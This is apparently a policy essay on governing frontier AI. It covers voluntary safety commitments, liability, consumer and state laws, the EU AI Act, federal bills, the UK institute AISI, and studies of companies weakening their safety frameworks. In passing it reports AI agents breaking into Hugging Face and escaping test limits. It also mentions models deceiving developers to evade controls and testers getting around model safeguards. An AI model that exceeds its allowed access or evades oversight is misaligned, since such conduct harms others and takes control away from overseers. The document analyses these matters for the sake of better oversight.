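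They must also be able to tell when a company has broken a promise. A journalist can probably find out whether Meta has hired an auditor by the new year, but hardly anyone outside Meta can judge whether its controls would catch a model that was learning to hack. Concern for reputation is therefore more likely to make companies keep visible promises than to make those promises adequate.

Customers can push for some kinds of safety more than others. Zuckerberg said the companies wanted to give "the American people and our customers confidence" that the technology works as intended. A bank has a strong reason to avoid an AI agent that might break into its systems, so a developer that neglects this danger could lose the bank's business. The bank has much less reason to pay extra for a filter that stops another user from making a pathogen.

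Courts could protect those outsiders too. Someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and judges often look at what similar companies do. For example, once most developers bring in outside evaluators, a developer that doesn't will have a harder time defending its choice. A widely kept promise can therefore raise the standard even for companies that never made it, including Microsoft and Amazon.

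Wildeford draws here on the researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who describe how existing law might hold a developer liable if careless development leads an AI to create a damaging computer worm, if a system pursues its goals in harmful ways, or if the developer fails to take reasonable steps against malicious use.

Wildeford also describes how regulators applied a 1991 law against robocalls to a new misuse of AI. A political consultant had used a clone of President Biden's voice in calls that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Regulators fined the consultant $6 million and the company that transmitted the calls $1 million. The case supports the claim that AI is not beyond the law, but it is weaker evidence that the law disciplines developers, since neither fine was imposed on the maker of the voice software.

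Developers now face lawsuits. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it was unclear which laws applied to harms from chatbots.

That uncertainty may make a company cautious, but it also obscures how much money a given safeguard would save in court. Lawsuits also normally come after the harm, and a company can pay damages only up to what it owns. That limit hardly matters for a data breach, but losses from a pandemic could far exceed the company's assets.

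### The Dumfries House Principles

Several developers signed another pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, in early December, after King Charles III invited developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. They also cover fairness, human dignity and the environment. It is unclear whether the principles are binding.

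The principles cover Microsoft, which did not sign the White House accord. But they are so broad that an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken one. The White House accord is much easier to check, at least on whether teams, auditors and board committees exist.

### Promises with public testing alongside

A government can also leave the voluntary commitments in place and fund an institute to test the companies' models. The company promises to give the institute early access and to fix any problems the testers find, and the institute assesses the model independently. Britain has taken roughly this approach since founding AISI.

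The American version began in June 2026, when Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers could give national security agencies early access to the systems with the strongest hacking abilities. The agencies cannot approve or block a release.

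Developers have reasons to like this arrangement. A well-funded public tester can find faults that a company missed and give customers some reassurance, and under a voluntary system the company still decides when to release its model. OpenAI has asked policymakers for more money for the US centre, CAISI.

Testing also benefits the public because it can fix a weakness in the argument from reputation. A company has little to fear from breaking a promise if no one outside can tell. If an institute finds that a safeguard fails and can publish the result, outsiders can see the broken promise, and it does more damage to the company's reputation. In this case, public research strengthens company commitments instead of replacing them.

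But this works only if the institute can publish its findings. A company that has granted access voluntarily can withdraw it after an embarrassing report. The White House accord doesn't resolve this problem. Its third layer allows for an "evaluator", which could in principle be a public institute, but the December timetable calls for companies to hire auditors. Faisal reports that the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so officials may get much of their information through a body that the companies run.

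### Objections and replies

Connor Martin helped run the US committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. By law, its agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin finds that the accord leaves others to create those conditions. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove a statement worded that way false. Martin also considers the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

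Supporters can answer part of this. The accord ends with a firmer statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", and the December dates came two months after Martin wrote. Officials can check whether a company has an auditor on 31 December, but they still can't do much if it doesn't, and having one is little evidence that the controls are effective.

Martin's objection about money is harder to answer. Companies will move staff and computing power to safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on a stronger model. The accord does not change that calculation, and the companies are under financial pressure. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion.

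Huang answers, in Duball's report, that "there's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". That is plausible for safety measures that customers want, such as keeping agents out of systems they shouldn't enter, but much less plausible for a safeguard that delays a release and mainly protects people who aren't customers.

A company loses less by slowing down if its rivals slow down too. The accord commits the six companies to regular meetings on standards. Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust rules so that developers could cooperate on safety, and Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly signal that officials would tolerate such cooperation. Even then, each company would have to trust the others to keep the agreement, and Microsoft, Amazon and foreign developers would remain outside it.

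Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects the whole approach. Duball quotes him as saying that the only way to reduce the harms is "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. Supporters can reply that some liability already exists and that promises may strengthen it. They can also say that the practical alternative to the accord was nothing, because Trump's opposition and a deadlocked Congress had ruled out a federal law in September 2026.

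This is a good reason to have signed the accord, but a weaker reason to rely on it. A commenter on Wildeford's essay worried that voluntary commitments might do harm by giving people a false sense of safety. If the accord makes legislators think someone is handling the problem, it could delay the law that its signatories say may eventually make sense.

Much of the case for flexible promises depends on learning from mistakes, and this is where it faces its most serious objection. When a dam at Austin, Pennsylvania, collapsed in 1911, it killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Wildeford points out that people can learn this way only if they survive the failure, and that an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to correct the rules. Supporters could fairly reply that a hasty law might also fail at its first test. Wildeford wants governments to applaud and support voluntary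 commitments, but still concludes that governments may have to impose stronger measures earlier than they normally would, even at the risk of bad trade-offs.

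## The case for binding rules that draw on public research

Developers do not have to act on a test result, and they can withdraw a voluntary commitment. People who favour binding rules think this lack of obligation matters more than whether the state or the company does the research. They want public research to supply the tests and thresholds, and the law to make developers apply them.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gives research institutions the role of informing the decision about which risks society should accept, but leaves the decision to a government that answers to Parliament. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff, a Democratic US senator from California, likes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wants a law requiring every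 company to accept them.

For the model that can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, the full arrangement would have five parts:

1. A public laboratory develops a test of how much the model helps a novice.
2. Legislators, or a regulator they appoint, decide how much help is too much.
3. The developer must run the test or let an outside examiner run it.
4. If the model exceeds the limit, the developer must add safeguards that work or hold the model back.
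5. An authority checks, and can fine the developer or stop the release.

One objection is that the science may not be ready for the first two parts. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes safety standards and the understanding of risks as "still nascent", and reports a debate about whether to create a new regulator soon or wait. A House of Commons Library briefing, *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

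Waiting doesn't avoid relying on immature science, though, because developers already use it to write the thresholds they apply when releasing models. A legislature can also start with duties that need no agreed threshold, such as giving testers access or reporting accidents, and add limits as the tests improve. The objection that the science is immature is strongest against a law that sets a numerical threshold now and makes it hard to change.

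### What the law can already do with a broken promise

Consumer law gives some voluntary promises legal force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who behave reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect their choices.

The FTC has used this power against technology companies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking promises about users' privacy, and the company settled by accepting an order that governed its conduct. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so Facebook could be fined only after it had broken its promises once and come under an order.

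The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency was relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. An investigation may end without any charge.

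Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry. California's suit, filed on 16 November, focuses more on conduct than advertising. The state argues that poor safeguards made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

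Consumer law is well suited to a claim that a chatbot is safe for children, because parents rely on the claim and a court can compare it with what happened. It is much less suited to the promises companies made in Seoul. Few customers have heard of them, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that they affected anyone's purchase. Many are also too vague to be false, since a company that promised to assess risks "as appropriate" can nearly always argue that it did.

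Even a successful deception case would only hold the company to what it has said. The FTC cannot use deception law to make a company promise something or strengthen a weak promise. A cautious lawyer might even advise a developer to publish less, since a court could find any specific claim untrue. To stop companies from avoiding liability by saying less, legislators have to make the promises compulsory.

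### Laws that make the promise compulsory

Before state legislators turned to making companies' safety promises compulsory, California's passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging in American states and abroad that companies should be required to implement and publish safety frameworks.

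| Law | Main duties | Start | Matching promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | Seoul promise to publish a framework; 2023 promise to share information on risks |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | The same |
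| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Law in force from the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | White House accord's outside auditor |
| European Union, AI Act | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 2023 promises on testing, security and information |

California's SB 53 closes some gaps in consumer law. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, even if no customer relied on those statements. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

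New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set the limits at $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it.

The Illinois law goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire an auditor by the end of 2026, but they could later let the auditor go without breaking any law. From 2028, a company covered by the Illinois law would break it by stopping its audits.

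The state laws give public research only a small role. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards, so companies could have to at least address NIST's otherwise voluntary guides in writing. But California sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and a developer can change its own limit if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

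Turning a promise into law can also narrow it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a June 2026 federal draft and finds that the states' definition of a critical safety incident generally requires actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The definition makes an exception for models that deceive their developers to evade controls. A developer might not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt, although a warning would be most useful then.

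### Public testers with legal powers in Europe

European law gives public experts a larger role. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. A panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission to a danger. The Commission can then demand access to the model and evaluate it, or appoint outside experts to evaluate it. If the evaluators find a serious risk, the Commission can tell the provider to reduce it or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

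This covers most of the five parts, except that the provider does not need anyone's approval before release. It must test the model and deal with the risks first, but public testers might not see the model until after customers do. The code of practice adds some detail. For example, a provider that follows it reports serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the model's weights, to the Commission within five days.

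Europe also has much larger fines. The maximum is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the example of the five developers, each lost $2 million by adopting the safeguard. A single $1 million fine would not make adopting it worthwhile, even if the state caught every violation. For a company with Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, 3% is $138 million. If the Commission caught one violation in ten and imposed the maximum each time, breaking the rule would cost about $14 million on average, far more than the $2 million cost of obeying it. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a developer may lose much more than $2 million by delaying an important release.

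The computing threshold shows how rough the science still is. California defines a frontier model with a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and nobody has shown that danger begins at either. Computing power is useful for deciding which developers to examine because it is easy to measure before anyone has tested the model. But it is a poor measure of danger, since a developer with better methods can build an equally capable model with less computing power.

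A threshold written into law may also go out of date. The European Commission can adjust its figure without a new Act, and it can have the code revised separately. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. These are reasonable ways to keep thresholds current, but they work only if officials know when a figure is outdated, which they can learn from public testing.

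Cost is a less serious objection to rules on the largest developers. The main duties in the California and New York laws apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which writing a framework is a small expense. Exempting smaller companies protects start-ups but leaves a gap, because a small company that builds on a powerful open model could have the weakest safeguards. For the big developers, delay would be a greater burden than the expense if a regulator had to approve each release.

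### The federal bills

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | Who can block a release | Status |
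|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government, but with no binding federal safety standards | Revised version, without the Republican who co-led the original |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve an advanced model before release | Introduced in the Senate |
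| SAFE AI Act, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the full arrangement. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the draft followed about two weeks later. Government evaluators would test a model even before the company used it internally, and the model would have to meet government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Commerce Department's testing centre could also limit how fast a company increased its models' capabilities and require a given level of human oversight.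 Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

Such a law would depend heavily on a well-funded testing centre. In a mark-up of a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a requirement to test before release binds companies only to the extent that the centre has the staff and tools to keep up. An overloaded centre would either delay safe models or let dangerous ones through.

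The other two bills would use private verifiers instead. In a statement supporting the original FRONTIER Act, reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman argues that no fixed set of rules will keep up with AI. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, and would rather have verifiers compete and be held accountable for real-world outcomes. This might produce better tests quickly, because a verifier could change its methods without waiting for Congress.

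It also risks capture, where a regulated industry gains control over those who are supposed to check it. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a lenient verifier may win more business than a strict one. Credit-rating agencies had much the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold risky securities paid for the ratings. A regulator could assign verifiers to companies, or publish how often each verifier missed a fault that later caused harm. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent.

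Government testers can be captured too. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, reported that a House of Lords committee had warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI. Evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to share its staff's views, or hope for a job there. Public research offers some protection if its methods are open, because outsiders can then question an evaluator's result, but open tests would also be easier to cheat on than secret ones.

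The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after enactment, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the Act in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. The delay would give the testing centre time to hire people and develop tests, but several generations of models could appear before the rules applied.

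Passing it will also take time. The original FRONTIER Act shows that Congress can write a bill quickly. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), seven weeks after publishing the draft it came from (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). But in mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. The sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs in the new Congress, where Democrats will have the majority.

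A federal law could also remove developers' existing duties under state law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal scholar Charlie Bullock called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the original FRONTIER Act took precedence only over new state laws on matters such as audits and incident reports. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that a Senate draft in September would create a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

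### What British MPs want for AISI

Britain has a strong public testing institute but no law on frontier AI, though the government once agreed that it needed one. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records a pledge to consult "shortly" on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. In January 2026, a speaker in the House of Lords complained that ministers had "stalled" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

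The same pledge included establishing AISI in law, mainly to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. That could make the institute harder for a later government to abolish, but it would not require companies to let it test their models.

Pressure for something stronger than voluntary commitments grew after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in July. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask whether such commitments were enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, Woollacott reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) that another parliamentary committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain.

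*Guardrails for growth* followed on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Liam Byrne chairs, calls AISI's work invaluable but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an accident. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants the government to protect and strengthen the institute's access to talent and its cooperation with developers. It also identifies ten gaps in British safeguards and recommends action on each. Several bear directly on what AISI can do:

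- no legal power to obtain access to models;
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release;
- no mandatory reporting of incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt a model.

The other gaps concern definitions of acceptable risk, controls on models during training and internal use, open-weight releases that nobody can withdraw, compensation for victims, and protection for whistleblowers. The committee also wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, even where no specific rule applies.

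In a House of Lords question reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models before their launch, but that Anthropic went ahead with release anyway. The peer asked ministers to let AISI delay or prevent such launches. A law granting that power would still need a standard for when to use it, because finding a weakness does not by itself show that a release is too dangerous.

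Giving AISI itself the power to stop a launch could also make its research harder. Companies share information with the institute partly because it cannot punish them, and their engineers might say less if it could. Parliament could avoid this by having AISI test models and letting another body decide whether to stop a launch. Companies would still know that AISI's findings could be used against them, but a legal right of access would make AISI less dependent on their goodwill.

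The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has moved some way towards the committee's position. In evidence to MPs on 30 November, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he set out four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks with rapid reporting of incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. The verifiers might work inside the laboratories. He offered the principles as the start of an international conversation and did not announce a bill.

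Britain has a particular reason to look abroad, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and, as the committee acknowledges, outside British jurisdiction. Legislators can regulate what companies sell in a country, wherever they build it, which partly answers the warning, often made by opponents of regulation, that strict rules will drive developers elsewhere. The AI Act does this, and Meta remained subject to it after refusing to sign the code of practice in July 2025. A company that moved its engineers out of Europe would gain little unless it also gave up its European customers.

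Britain has a smaller market, so a developer might delay or withhold a product there. Rules on sales also do little to control open-weight models, which anyone can download from abroad. The committee has therefore asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

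## Whether companies have kept their promises

A government needs to know whether companies keep their promises before it decides whether to rely on those promises, replace them or turn them into law. Companies have kept some, failed to keep others and rewritten many. Most of the evidence comes from documents that companies publish about themselves, so it is much easier to find out whether a company has written something down than whether it has acted on it.

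### The White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the 2023 promises, including the 15 that signed that year and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the promises' own wording. Two of them separately searched for evidence in documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. They gave the same answer in 363 of the 480 cases, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

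One question comes from the seventh promise, in which companies commit to "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content. To earn the point, a company had to:

1. publicly identify such a team;
2. publish evidence that the team had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both.

Of the 16 companies, only Google and Inflection scored above zero. They had made trust and safety assessments part of preparing a model for launch, and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the 14 that scored zero.

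This kind of scoring rewards disclosure. A company with a powerful safety team would get zero if it had published nothing about the team's powers, and describing a team in detail would earn the point even if the company then ignored the team's advice. Only the sixth promise, on public reporting, committed companies to publishing what they did, so a company that published nothing about the other seven may still have kept them.

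An outsider could confirm only about half of what a typical company had promised, with an average score of 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Three questions covered cybersecurity, detecting disloyal staff and limiting access to the weights. Eleven companies got no points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two each, and Amazon and Google got one each, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48.

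A zero here is weak evidence of poor security, because a company has good reason not to reveal how it protects its models. Some of the eleven companies also build few models of their own. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company earned each of the three points, so the others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker.

Some high scores are just as hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, but several earned those points automatically because they make no AI audio or images. The eight that do averaged 84%. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation there. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the promise was too vague for a stricter test.

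The study is still the only detailed scoring of all eight promises, but its evidence is two years old, and several of the companies have since changed their policies a great deal.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check because it had a deadline. The original 16 signatories agreed to publish before the next AI summit, in France, as Computer Weekly reported at the time. That summit opened on 10 February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* recorded the position soon afterwards, when there were 20 signatories:

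| Position in March 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Had published a draft | xAI |
| Had published something related | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Had published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |

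xAI finished its framework in August 2025, six months late. 01.AI and MiniMax had signed only days before the summit, so they had little time, but the delay lasted much longer than that. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, still listed the same six companies as having published nothing. Mistral and Z.ai had no public framework in June 2026 either, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral has signed the European code of practice, which requires it to give regulators a framework, so it may have one that the public cannot read.

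Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, also graded the contents of the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

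The scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and nearly all scored zero on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has identified yet. Aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their practices, so the low scores partly reflect how young the field is. But a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

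In the Future of Life Institute's index, a panel of seven experts grades companies from A to F. The newest edition, July 2026, covers evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | 2023 promises an outsider could confirm (Wang and colleagues) | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
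| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C− |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | D |
| Mistral | did not sign | no framework | F |

Microsoft did well on showing what it had done about its 2023 promises, but its framework commits it to fairly little.

Besides the shortage of numerical thresholds, the panel's main complaint was about who has the final say on releasing a model. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the wishes of its executives. The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model depends on someone having that power.

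The index also records how far companies have put their frameworks into practice. Anthropic and Meta have implemented most of theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still implementing theirs. Much of this information comes from the companies' own survey answers, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

### How companies have revised their frameworks

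The Seoul text lets a company make revisions if it explains them publicly, so a weaker new version does not necessarily break a promise. A change that the company does not mention comes close to breaking one.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks line by line, across twelve revisions. A change counted only if it altered the substance of a commitment, such as what it covered, when it applied or how strongly it bound the company. Of the roughly 300 existing commitments that changed in this way, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to a different document.

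That figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. If they count too, the weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up 48% of all the changes. The balance also varied a great deal from one revision to another:

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, Beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
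| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |

These counts give every commitment equal weight, although a pledge to stop training a dangerous model matters far more than a detail about reporting. Zhu was the only person who classified the changes, and Claude models did the first pass and the checks. Two other models reclassified a sample and also classified most changes as weakenings. The disagreements were mainly over how clearly a company had announced a change.

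Companies explained eight of the twelve revisions in a changelog or an announcement. xAI made the other four and published no explanation for them. For 30% of the changes in the eight explained revisions, the explanation did not mention even the general kind of change. For another 34%, it mentioned the kind of change but not the change itself. If both groups count as unannounced, 70% of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what is new.

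Since January 2026, California has required developers to justify material changes, but companies were no more open in the five revisions after that date than in the three before it. A company can satisfy the law by giving its reasons in general terms. Zhu would require a list of every change, showing whether each one made the commitment stronger or weaker.

Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 of its framework, published in February 2026, replaced this with a commitment to *consider* pausing, depending partly on what competitors were doing. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

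That is a serious argument wherever safety depends on the least careful developer. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, though it could still hope then that they, or the law, would follow its example. It explained the main change openly and at length, but was less open about others, such as dropping a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, the largest.

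One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still raised the grade for Anthropic's framework to B−, from C+ in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. The reviewers credited detailed thresholds and outside reviews, and each could decide how much weight to give them. A framework can therefore get a better grade while promising less on the point that matters most.

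In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions limit what OpenAI can do, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. The same revision turned a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" into something OpenAI may do at its discretion. None of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this change.

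Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on its panel, as saying that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The companies' frameworks do not go that far, since they still require safeguards for dangerous models, but the promise to pause even if others do not has largely gone. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

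### Computing power and late reports

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It publicly promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The pledge was separate from OpenAI's promises to the White House and was unusually specific for one about safety research.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Half a dozen people familiar with its work said that it never received anything close to the promised 20% of computing power, and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to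 daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

The promise was less precise than it looked. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. The 20% was also a share of the computing power that OpenAI had in July 2023. If that was 100 units and the company's total doubled every year, the total would be 800 by July 2026. Twenty units spread evenly over four years would be 5 a year, or 0.6% of that total, and 20 units every year would be 2.5%.

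OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. After five US senators raised the matter, it told them it would continue to uphold the promise. NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, then described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI could meet that commitment without giving the Superalignment team close to 20%. The new commitment may also be larger, because it no longer mentions the computing power of 2023. But outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI is keeping it without knowing which work the company counts as safety.

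Google failed to keep a much easier promise. In late March 2025, it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had planned to publish the card when the model became generally available.

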